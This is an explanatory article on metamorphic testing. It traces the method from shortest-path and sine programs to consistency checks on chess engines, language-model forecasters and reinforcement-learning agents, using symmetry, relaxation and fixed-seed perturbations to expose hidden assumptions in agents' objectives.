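# Metamorphic Rule Changes as a Test for Hidden Assumptions in Agent Objectives

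## What is metamorphic testing, and how does it apply to an agent's objective?

Metamorphic testing is a method of checking software without knowing the correct output. The tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. If the program is correct, the two outputs should have a predictable relation, and a pair that breaks it reveals a fault. Software engineers first used the method on numerical programs, compilers and search engines. Researchers later applied it to machine-learning systems, including agents, which are programs that observe an environment and choose actions in it. With an agent, the tester can change the environment, for instance by moving an obstacle or renaming an object. If an agent's results get much worse after a change that has nothing to do with its task, the earlier good results depended on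 something that the task description left out.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a table of known answers or a human expert. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a test input. A standard example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester could compare the lengths of all the paths, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network.

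Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers studied the inputs on which a program failed and ignored those on which it seemed to succeed. They proposed building new tests from the apparent successes, on the working assumption that the program still had a bug. For the path program, the new test swaps the two ends. If every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest distance from a to c equals the shortest distance from c to a, so the tester can compare the program's two answers without knowing the correct distance.

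Their example with linear equations is more surprising because substituting the solution back into the equations provides an easy oracle. They planted a bug in the step that picks which equation to work with next. On one set of three equations, the faulty program still returned the right solution, so substitution would not have revealed the bug. When they swapped the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

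Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, describe earlier work that tested numerical programs against mathematical identities. They credit the 1998 report with extending the idea to relations of any type, including inequalities. In one of their examples, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. On Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), describes a test of two widely used C compilers, GCC and LLVM. The testers deleted statements that a program never executed on a given input and checked that the compiled program still behaved the same on that input. They found over 100 faults with this simple relation.

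### The definition, worked through on the sine function

A metamorphic relation states how a system's outputs must relate to one another when its inputs relate to one another in a given way. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing trained agents, write it for a program P and any two inputs x and y as

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

A metamorphic relation requires the outputs to satisfy rₒ whenever the inputs satisfy rᵢ. The original input x is the source case, and the changed input y derived from it is the follow-up case. The general definition allows more than two inputs, and a follow-up case may depend on an earlier output. For example, a tester can pick a point on the path that the program returned and check that the distances of the two legs add up to the total. A condition on a single output, such as a sine lying between −1 and 1, is a useful check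 but not a metamorphic relation.

The sine function satisfies the identity sin(π − x) = sin x. Here rᵢ is "y = π − x" and rₒ is "the two outputs are equal", up to rounding. Suppose a programmer computes the sine from its series, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + …, but mistakenly stops after the fourth term. For x = 1 the program prints 0.8415, which is right to four places. For the follow-up case, π − 1 or about 2.1416, it prints 0.8390. The outputs differ by more than rounding, so the tester knows the program is faulty without looking up either sine. The violation does not show which output is wrong.

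In *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (2004), Chen, Kuo and colleagues tested another faulty sine program. It gave correct answers at all five angles whose sines people usually know by heart (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). They used each of these angles as a source case for ten relations. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x failed at two angles, another relation failed at all five, and two relations never failed.

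### Why passing proves little

A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition of correctness. Every correct program satisfies it, so a program that violates it must be wrong, provided the tester has stated the relation properly. It is not a sufficient condition, because wrong programs can satisfy it too. The seventh-century Indian mathematician Bhāskara I approximated the sine between 0 and π by

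16x(π − x) / (5π² − 4x(π − x)).

Replacing x with π − x leaves this formula unchanged, so a program that uses it passes the test at every angle in that range. But the program prints 0.8402 at both x = 1 and x = π − 1, where the true value is 0.8415.

A much worse program, one that returns zero for every input, would still satisfy nine of the ten relations in the 2004 experiment. Almost all of them require sums and products of sines to cancel out, and zeros always cancel. The one it fails is sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, which was one of the two relations that the planted bug never violated. A relation's usefulness depends on the fault, which the tester does not know in advance.

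A practical approach is to use several relations of different kinds. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues cite a study of six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a true oracle could detect. This is encouraging for ordinary software, though they also ask for studies on larger programs. They add that showing a program satisfies even one relation on every input requires a proof, because testing cannot establish it.

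### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. Consider an agent in a maze on a grid. The state is the full situation at one moment, which here is the layout of the maze and the agent's position. The actions are steps north, south, east and west. The transition rules determine which state follows each action, so a step into open space moves the agent and a step into a wall leaves it in place. The reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, here −1 for every step until it reaches the exit. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, which in this maze means taking the shortest route.

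An agent may not observe the whole state. Gross and colleagues mention the hidden dynamics of a physical system, which affect what happens next but may not appear in the agent's observations. A tester therefore cannot fairly expect a policy to respond at once to a change it cannot detect.

Now suppose that the walls are grey, that the shortest route takes 12 steps, and that the stated task is to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. A rule perturbation is a deliberate, known change to an environment's dynamics, objects, labels, goal position or scoring. Two such changes come with clear expectations:

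- The tester paints the walls blue. Exactly the same steps are possible as before, so the best route is unchanged and the agent should still reach the exit in 12 steps.
- The tester opens a gap in a wall. Every route that was open before is still open, so the best route now takes 12 steps or fewer. It cannot take 13.

The first expectation is an invariance relation, which requires the output to stay the same. The second is a directional relation, which requires the output to change in a stated way. This one is one-sided, because the gap may lead nowhere and leave the best route at 12, but it must not make the best route worse. A change that makes a task no harder is called a relaxation. The names of the two relations follow *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which adapted metamorphic testing to language software. For example, changing a place name in a tweet about an airline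 should not change whether a program labels the tweet positive, and adding "You are lame." should not make the label more positive.

A hidden assumption is a fact about the environment that a result depends on but the stated task does not mention. Suppose every maze in training had grey walls and the policy learned to recognise walls by their grey colour. It performs perfectly in grey mazes but walks into the walls when a tester paints them blue. Its good results depended on the hidden assumption that walls are grey. Recognising walls by colour was a shortcut, which is a way of scoring well that works only while a hidden assumption holds.

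The maze also shows how a bad policy can pass. A policy that has memorised the 12 steps and replays them blindly is unaffected by the blue paint. It also still arrives in 12 steps after the gap is made, even if a route of 8 has opened up. Exchanging the start and the exit would expose it, because the best route still takes 12 steps but the memorised steps now begin at the wrong end and will normally run into a wall. In experiments that Chen and colleagues described in 2004, the same exchange revealed more faults in a shortest-path program than any other relation they tried. They attributed this to the program having to search in the opposite direction, and argued that a relation works best when the second run differs most from the first.

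### Testing the reward, the evaluation or the policy

An agent's objective is spread across several steps. A designer states a task, a reward function expresses it as numbers, training uses those numbers to produce a policy, and an evaluation checks whether the policy is good. A hidden assumption can enter at any step, so the tester has to decide which part to treat as P.

When P is the reward function, its input is a record of behaviour and its output is the reward for that behaviour. The same walk through a maze should receive the same total reward after the maze is repainted. Suppose the designer adds a penalty for bumping into walls, and the code detects a bump by looking for grey pixels. Once the walls are repainted another colour, the code misses the bumps and the penalties stop. This is a fault in the reward function, whether or not any policy has learned to exploit it yet.

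An evaluation takes an agent's behaviour on a set of tasks as input and outputs a score. Suppose it marks each run by comparing it with a stored 12-step solution. If the tester opens a gap that allows an 8-step route, a capable agent will take it and the evaluation will mark the run wrong. A tester who looked only at the score would blame the agent. The same problem arises when a language model is scored by a verifier, a program that checks the model's answer and returns the reward.

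With a policy, the input is a situation or a whole environment, and the tester must choose what to count as the output. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) relates states to actions, without assuming that any particular action is correct. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents built on language models, compares end states instead. Two wordings of a request to book a meeting should leave the same meeting in the calendar, whatever steps the agent took. Comparing outcomes is safer when there are several good ways to do a task. For example, if a maze has two 12-step routes, an agent that switches from one to the other after the maze is repainted has done nothing wrong.

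In a directional example from Gross and colleagues, a policy that lands a spacecraft should use more thrust under stronger gravity. They also tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They took cases that the policy could solve, made each one easier by reducing the pole's initial tilt, and found over 100 in which the policy then failed. The count depends on a smaller tilt always being easier, which may be false for a pole that is already swinging back towards the vertical.

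Work on agents is still a small part of the field. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies 70 studies up to April 2026 that apply the method to language models or systems built on them, with agents as one target among several. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists new relations for agent systems as an open problem.

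Rule perturbation resembles three more familiar practices. An adversarial attack also changes the policy's input, but the attacker searches for the most damaging change and usually falsifies the observation without changing the environment. In the spacecraft example, the attacker makes the altitude reading too high and the agent fires its engine too late. A rule perturbation changes the environment itself, and the tester chooses it because the right response is known beforehand. Randomised training environments vary colours, masses or layouts while the agent is still learning. This is meant to make the policy more robust, and doesn't check how two results relate. An ordinary held-out test set consists of cases that the developers kept out of training, each with its own known answer. These cases usually come from the same source as the training data and, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out,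 contain the same biases. If every maze in the collection has grey walls, the unseen mazes will too, and a policy that looks for grey will get a perfect score.

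## What has metamorphic testing found in machine-learning systems, and how often is an alarm false?

People usually build machine-learning programs to answer unanswered questions, so testers face the oracle problem. Murphy and colleagues looked for changes to a data set that have a predictable effect on the result in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (Hasan, 2009) lists six such changes: shuffling the data, reversing it, adding a constant to every number, multiplying every number by a constant, removing data, and adding data.

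Suppose a classifier identifies a flower by finding the most similar flowers in its training data. If the tester converts every length from centimetres to millimetres, the same flowers are still the most similar, so the answer should not change. If the tester swaps the names of two species throughout the training data, the names should swap in the answers.

Relations like these had mixed success. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) cites work that used them to expose programming errors in image classifiers. It also cites an evaluation by Saha and Kanewala, who planted a large set of faults in classifiers and found that the relations from earlier studies detected a limited share of them. In response, Spieker and Gotlieb built a program that learns, by trial and error, which relation is most likely to fail on a given image.

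Swapping species names tests the learning program, but metamorphic testing can also test what a particular model has learned. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) added stray laser points to a car's sensor data, outside the area where the car could drive. The points should not have hidden anything inside that area, but the system then missed obstacles there. Its earlier good results had depended on a hidden assumption about data from outside the driving area. For language software, Zheng and colleagues credit CheckList, the 2020 method of Ribeiro and colleagues, with exposing basic failures in commercial products. CheckList is a grid of language skills and test types, including the invariance and directional tests described above.

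### Chess engines stronger than their testers

The best chess engines play far better than any human, so no human can say how good a difficult position is. But even a beginner can recognise two positions that must be equally good. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They made four changes that should not affect a position's rating and counted how often the rating changed.

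| Change to the position | Positions tested | Moved by more than 0.05 | Moved by more than 0.25 | Moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

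The large violations are rare, but some are serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black made the move, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. The small violations mean less, because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on and even a perfect engine's rating would shift slightly after the best move. Fluri and colleagues did not count such discrepancies as failures.

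Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that produced the worst violations, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low violation rate on randomly chosen cases is therefore weak evidence of how an engine will do against someone who is looking for its weak points. Stockfish, an engine with a different search method, also violated all the relations.

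They tested a directional relation on bail decisions by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asking whether to grant bail. They then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but changed its decision when the record got worse.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

We can't yet check whether a forecast for 2035 is right, but we can check whether the probabilities a model gives for an event happening and not happening add up to 1. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 175 such pairs of probabilities, and the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of them. Rewording a question moved the forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. When they told the model to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, failures on opposite pairs fell to 2.9%, but failures under rewording rose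 to 17.3%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the work to ten relations and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. If a forecaster gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning an election, the bettor can sell a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed on more than half of the pairs of opposite events.

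They also checked whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. On questions from prediction websites, violations of one relation between conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so models that broke it more tended to be less accurate. But on questions drawn from news articles, violations of the relation for opposite pairs had a correlation of −0.36 with the score, a weak tendency for models that broke it more to be more accurate.

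A forecaster that answers 50% to everything shows why the relations differ so much. It satisfies seven of the ten, much as a program that always returns zero satisfies most of the sine relations. Two of the three it breaks involve conditional probabilities, and those two tracked accuracy best by the betting measure. Paleka and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's answers until no sure profit remained. This made the model more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on the others or its accuracy.

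Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the chance that a stock's next-day return would fall in a given range. In one set of answers, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the next and 81.67% to the two combined. Betting equal amounts on the two separate ranges and against the combined one yields a sure profit of about 1.1% of the total stake. This was an unusually bad case for GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 0.2%, but the worst of the fifteen models averaged about 20%.

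They also tried an invariance relation, under which adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt should not change the forecast. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less consistent, and some remarks increased the sure profit about tenfold. The inconsistency almost disappeared when the model saw all fourteen questions about a stock at once instead of one at a time.

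Training for accuracy reduces violations somewhat. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting questions lowered its violation scores by 15% on the betting measure, although it got worse on opposite pairs. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model to revise a forecaster's answers to a group of related questions after reading the answers and the reasoning behind them. This cut the violations of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 82–90% and improved its Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting the numbers to obey the rules of probability removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the reasoning, and violations seem more useful for identifying forecasts to reconsider than as errors to correct by arithmetic.

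### Half a million tests of language models

The broadest study of language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025). They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. They ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 1,000 examples from each of four benchmarks. The tasks were answering a question about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

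*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a paper on the tool itself, gives an example with a later model, GPT-4o. In the passage, the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question is which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it cannot tell. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" when LLMORPH added random spaces to the input, so LLMORPH flagged the pair.

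In about 561,000 tests, models violated the metamorphic relation being tested 18% of the time. The rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. It varied more by task, with 12% for questions about a passage and 32% for naming relations. It varied most by metamorphic relation, from nearly zero to 80%.

The benchmarks included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check what the tool missed. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answer to the source case was wrong but the pair satisfied the relation; in another 10%, the source answer was wrong and the pair violated the relation. The tool therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers, probably because a model that misreads a text often misreads the changed version in the same way. In 11% of the tests, the source answer was right but the pair violated the relation, and an ordinary test with an answer key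 would have passed these cases.

They then inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. They took three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that failed thousands of times counted no more than one that failed rarely. The 38% is therefore not quite the share of false alarms among all the violations. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of language software had reported rates between 0 and 57%.

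All three models are old, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The share of false alarms may be a better guide to newer models, since it was similar for all three and depends largely on how the tester changes the text and compares the answers.

### Three causes of false alarms

**The change alters the meaning.** This was the most common cause of false alarms in the sample. Under one relation, a misspelling should not change the answer, so LLMORPH replaced "capital" with "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" If a model no longer recognises the question, a different answer is not a fault. The opposite error occurs with directional relations, when the tester expects a different answer but the tool has changed the input too little to justify one.

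Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review doesn't change the label "positive", but it can reasonably raise a numerical score. Zheng and colleagues report a study of tools for finding defects in computer code, in which many publicly shared, supposedly harmless transformations changed what the code did. This happened even though code has an exact meaning, which should make harmless changes easier to guarantee.

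**The metamorphic relation was never valid.** It may require something that correct answers need not satisfy. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I may say "son" one time and "successor" the next. Both are right, so a metamorphic relation that requires the same answer twice is invalid for this question. Such cases made up 24% of the false alarms in the task of naming relations.

The program that compares the answers can introduce the same error. LLMORPH treats two free-form answers as equal if a separate language model gives them a similarity score of at least 0.8. The score was often too low when one answer was "unknown" and the other said the same thing in different words. These cases accounted for 31% of the false alarms on questions about a passage. Terragni concedes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle".

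An invalid relation can be hard to spot even when the outputs are simple. Suppose the flower classifier labels a flower by a vote among the four most similar flowers in its training data. Two are irises and two are lilies, and the program breaks ties alphabetically, so it prints "iris". The tester swaps the two names throughout the training data and expects "lily", but the vote is still tied and the program prints "iris" again. This is a fault if, according to the program's documentation, names make no difference. Otherwise the relation is invalid, and the tester has learned how the program breaks ties.

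In *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2020) proposed a method in which a violation can correct the tester's understanding of a system instead of exposing a fault in it. The tester may have a hidden assumption too, and a violation alone does not show whether the tester or the system is wrong. To decide, someone has to check whether the stated task really implies the relation.

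**The output varies by chance.** A language model can give two different answers to the same input, so when a changed input gets a different answer, the change may not be the cause. Repeating the unchanged input shows how much answers vary by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked each forecasting question four times in the same words and concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so chance cannot have been the main cause there either.

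Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. Repetition can rule out chance as the cause of a failure, but it is a poor way to filter out false alarms. In the sample they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. The figure was 46% where the change had altered the text's meaning, because the model received the same garbled text every time.

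A violation caused by chance is a false alarm about the change, which had no effect. The violation may still matter to the user. Fluri and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a model with high-stakes decisions if it often contradicts itself through randomness alone.

### Relations written by language models

Finding relations used to be the slowest part of the method, because it requires someone who knows what the program should do. Zheng and colleagues count 34 studies that use language models for some of this work. Some models read requirements, user manuals or tax law and propose relations, which another step can turn into code. Others work from source code. MR-Coupler, for example, looks for pairs of functions that call each other or affect the same data, then asks a language model how their results should be related.

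Luu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for metamorphic relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including relations for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but a large portion were vague, unjustified or wrong. Zhang and colleagues later tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 37 systems. The models produced many valid relations, including some that human testers had overlooked, but also a number that sounded plausible and were false. Such relations are dangerous because a single one can raise a false alarm in every test built on it.

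Researchers have tried several ways of catching bad metamorphic relations proposed by language models. For the CARLA driving simulator, the tester gives the model a fixed set of patterns to fill in, and an expert reviews the results. SVPrompt-MR has the model check its own proposals against domain knowledge, then revises them after experts comment. On a program for the safety design of heat and water flow, it reproduced all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more. For augmented-reality apps, Bose and colleagues had several models debate whether a relation applied to a piece of code, which made the verdicts more stable and more often correct.

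Self-checking and debate take little effort, but models with similar training may share a misunderstanding and approve it. The same risk arises when a language model changes the text. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the three models under test, to write their more complicated follow-up cases, such as paraphrases. They acknowledge that this may have biased the results and suggest using a separate model for the rewriting.

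## Which rule changes tell a tester in advance how an agent should respond?

A tester needs a reason to trust a relation before building tests on it. For agents, that reason usually comes from the environment. A tester who knows how a change affects the possible runs also knows something about the best result any policy could achieve. Four families of change allow this reasoning, each under its own condition.

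| Family | Example | Expected response | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming or symmetry | Give the whole board a quarter turn | The same result, with the actions turned too | Every action keeps its effect and its reward under the new names |
| Relaxation | Remove an obstacle | No more failures than before | Whatever worked before still has a working counterpart |
| Directional change | Strengthen gravity | A stated quantity rises or falls | Good behaviour always moves that quantity the same way, and the agent can detect the change |
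| Small change of starting state | Move the start by a few centimetres | Nearly the same behaviour | Nearby situations lead to nearby outcomes and call for similar actions |

### Symmetry, and rules that a policy learned in only one direction

A symmetry relabels states and actions without changing the rules. If an action leads from one state to another, the relabelled action must lead from the relabelled first state to the relabelled second one, with the same probability and reward. Every run then has a counterpart with the same total reward, so the best achievable total does not change.

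A tester can easily break this condition by accident. On a road where traffic is fast in the left lane and slow in the right, swapping the lanes is a symmetry only if the tester swaps the speeds too. The tester also has to translate the agent's controls. If output 0 means "north" and the tester changes it to mean "east", a policy that has no way to detect the change will fail even if nothing is wrong with it.

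LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, uses symmetries to find behavior that a policy has learned in one situation but not in its mirror images. It records 600 episodes of a trained policy and extracts if-then rules that match the policy's choices at least 90% of the time. A metamorphic relation then turns each rule into new ones. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026) gives an example in which "if there is food to the south, go south" becomes "if there is food to the east, go east". LEGIBLE then forces the agent to obey the new rules as it plays. If the average reward rises significantly, the policy had failed to learn the rule in the other directions.

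One policy showed a weakness in Pac-Man, where the agent eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. It had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food that way. For other directions, its rules in the largest maze had extra conditions, up to six in all, so whether it avoided a wall depended on facts unrelated to walls. Enforcing the simple rule in every direction raised the score.

Across six Pac-Man levels, 8–16% of the generalised rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 0–4% of randomly generated ones. On five driving tasks, the generalised rule sets revealed a weakness only 5–16% of the time, and random rules did so more often on three of the five, reaching 24% on one. The driving relations exchanged left and right lane changes and treated the other vehicles as interchangeable, which may not suit those roads. The 5% rate is also no higher than the significance test would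 produce by chance.

Enforcing a selection of the rules that helped still raised the average score in the largest Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the policy for twice as long gave an average of 1,552. A wrong relation does little harm here because LEGIBLE discards any rule that does not raise the reward, though this safeguard assumes that the reward function is sound.

For robots, a tester can compare the path taken as well as the outcome. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) defines five relations for how a change of input should affect a robot's trajectory. It applies them to five models that turn camera images and everyday-language instructions into motor commands. Besides unfinished tasks, the violations included several types of failure that a count of successes would have missed.

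### Relaxation, and the proof that a failure was avoidable

When an agent crashes, the tester wants to know whether a better agent would have crashed too, because some crashes are unavoidable, such as when a car starts a metre from a wall at full speed. Deciding directly whether a crash was avoidable requires the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that doesn't require that policy.

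P(π, s) is the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s, and P\*(s) is the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve from s. The policy has a fault at s if P(π, s) is greater than P\*(s).

Now take a second state, t, that relaxes s. This means that for every policy starting from s, there is a policy starting from t that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same chance events. Apply this to the best policy for s. Its counterpart fails from t no more often than the original fails from s, so P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). The policy under test can't beat the best one, so P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s). Suppose the tester observes that π fails more often from t than from s. Then

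P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

and π has a fault at t. If π fails 10% of the time from s and 25% of the time from t, some policy fails at most 10% of the time from t, and at least 15 percentage points of the failures there were avoidable. The tester learns this without ever calculating P\*.

Eniser and colleagues illustrate the argument with a car on a two-lane highway. The agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and must reach the end of the road without a collision. The other cars stay in their lanes at constant speed. The tester relaxes a state by removing a car ahead of the agent. Any sequence of actions that avoids all the original cars will also avoid the remaining ones, so if the policy gets through the original traffic but crashes after the car is removed, the crash was avoidable.

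The argument depends on the other cars moving as they did before the change. On a real road, the removed car might have been holding up the one behind it, which would now speed up and reach the agent sooner. The agent's old manoeuvres might then cause a collision, in which case removing the car would not be a relaxation.

Eniser and colleagues also tested a lunar lander and a two-legged walking robot. They lowered the ground for the lander and smoothed the terrain for the robot. Both changes are plausible relaxations, but copying the old actions is no longer enough. The engine firings that brought the lander to rest on the old surface would leave it above the new one. The tester must also assume that a lander at rest just above the ground can cover the remaining distance safely.

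### Fixed seeds and paired runs

Environments often contain chance events, such as a car joining the highway. A simulator generates them from a number called the random seed, and the same seed produces the same events. A tester can therefore run the policy on the source case and the follow-up case with the same seed, so that a difference in outcome comes from the change and not from chance.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's randomness. The policy may add randomness of its own, so they make it always choose its most likely action.

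Pairing two runs by giving them the same seed can fail without warning. Many simulators draw random numbers one after another from a single sequence. If the tester removes a car that would have used one of those numbers, the next car gets it instead, and every later event may differ. Giving each car its own sequence avoids this.

If the policy succeeds from s and fails from the easier t under the same fixed seed, some policy would have succeeded from t under that seed. But the failing policy may still have chosen well. Suppose cars join the left lane more often than the right, so the agent keeps right, and under this seed a car joins on the right and causes a crash. Keeping left would have worked this time but would be worse on average. Eniser and colleagues call such a case a "seed-bug" and treat it as a practical substitute for a true fault. Finding one takes much less computation, since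 it needs one run per state, whereas they estimated each failure probability from 50 runs.

Making the changes is mostly programming. Gimitest, the tool by Gross and colleagues, wraps an existing environment and lets the tester alter it at the start of any episode, or before and after any step. It works with simulators that follow the common Gymnasium and PettingZoo interfaces and can log every action for later comparison. It can't yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues have not studied it with outside simulators such as CARLA. It also can't determine whether a relation is valid.

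### How many faults the relaxation test found

Highway is simple enough for a perfect checker, which provides a baseline for counting the faults that the relaxation test missed. The test found 553.2 faulty states on average over eight runs, and the perfect checker found 588.7. With one fixed seed per state, the figures were 71.2 and 79.8. The fixed-seed counts are lower because a policy that fails too often from some state may still succeed under the one seed the tester tried.

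All three policies were well trained, with average rewards close to the best achievable on the lander and the walker. At least half of the raw failures on the lander were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have been wrong at least half the time. The fixed-seed test produced few such false alarms. When Eniser and colleagues reran each of its lander findings 50 times, 98% still counted as faults.

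The proof rules out false alarms only when the failure probabilities are exact. Eniser and colleagues estimated each probability from only 50 runs, which gives noisy results, and compared each state with up to 500 harder versions of it. A policy that fails 10% of the time will complete 50 runs without failing about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Among 500 comparisons, this is likely to happen two or three times, and each time the easier state will look worse than the harder one. Eniser and colleagues leave confidence bounds to future work. The fixed-seed test avoids the problem because each of its runs either succeeds or fails.

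A tester can also show that a failure was avoidable by finding a policy that succeeds. Betten and colleagues keep a test case only if at least one of a set of policies passes it. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with earlier versions of itself from training and reports a fault wherever an earlier version did better. Neither method needs a metamorphic relation, but policies from the same training environment may share a hidden assumption. If they all recognise walls by their grey colour, they will all fail in a blue maze, and Betten and colleagues' filter will discard that maze as possibly unsolvable. A tester who knows that repainting leaves every route open can keep the maze, because it is still solvable.

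### Why the changes should be small

A relaxation test produces a violation only if the policy does worse on the easier task. If the tester clears the whole highway, even a poor policy will reach the end, and the test will find no violation. The tester can also start from a state where the policy crashes and look for a harder one where it succeeds, but adding ten cars will probably make it crash there too. Eniser and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time, for example by adding or removing a single car.

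This differs from the earlier finding that a shortest-path program revealed most faults when the tester exchanged the two ends, which changed the computation a great deal, because the two tests use different relations. The exchange requires the two distances to be equal, so any discrepancy violates the relation, however different the computations were. A relaxation only requires the result to be no worse, so the easier the tester makes the task, the more easily a bad policy can pass.

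Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, removed some of this slack by calculating how much a change should matter. Let c(s) be the cost of the policy's plan from s, such as its number of steps, and h\*(s) the lowest possible cost. Suppose the best cost from t is at most C higher than from s, but the policy's cost is more than C higher. Then

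c(t) − h\*(t) > c(s) − h\*(s) ≥ 0,

so the policy's plan from t is not the best one. The change may now make the task harder, as long as the tester can limit how much harder. If a new obstacle costs at most 2 extra steps to avoid and the policy takes 5 extra, it wastes at least 3.

C can also be negative when the change is certain to make the task easier by some amount. A negative C catches the maze policy that memorised a 12-step route and passed the plain relaxation test. When a gap opens an 8-step route, the shortest route becomes at least 4 steps shorter, so a policy that still takes 12 steps fails.

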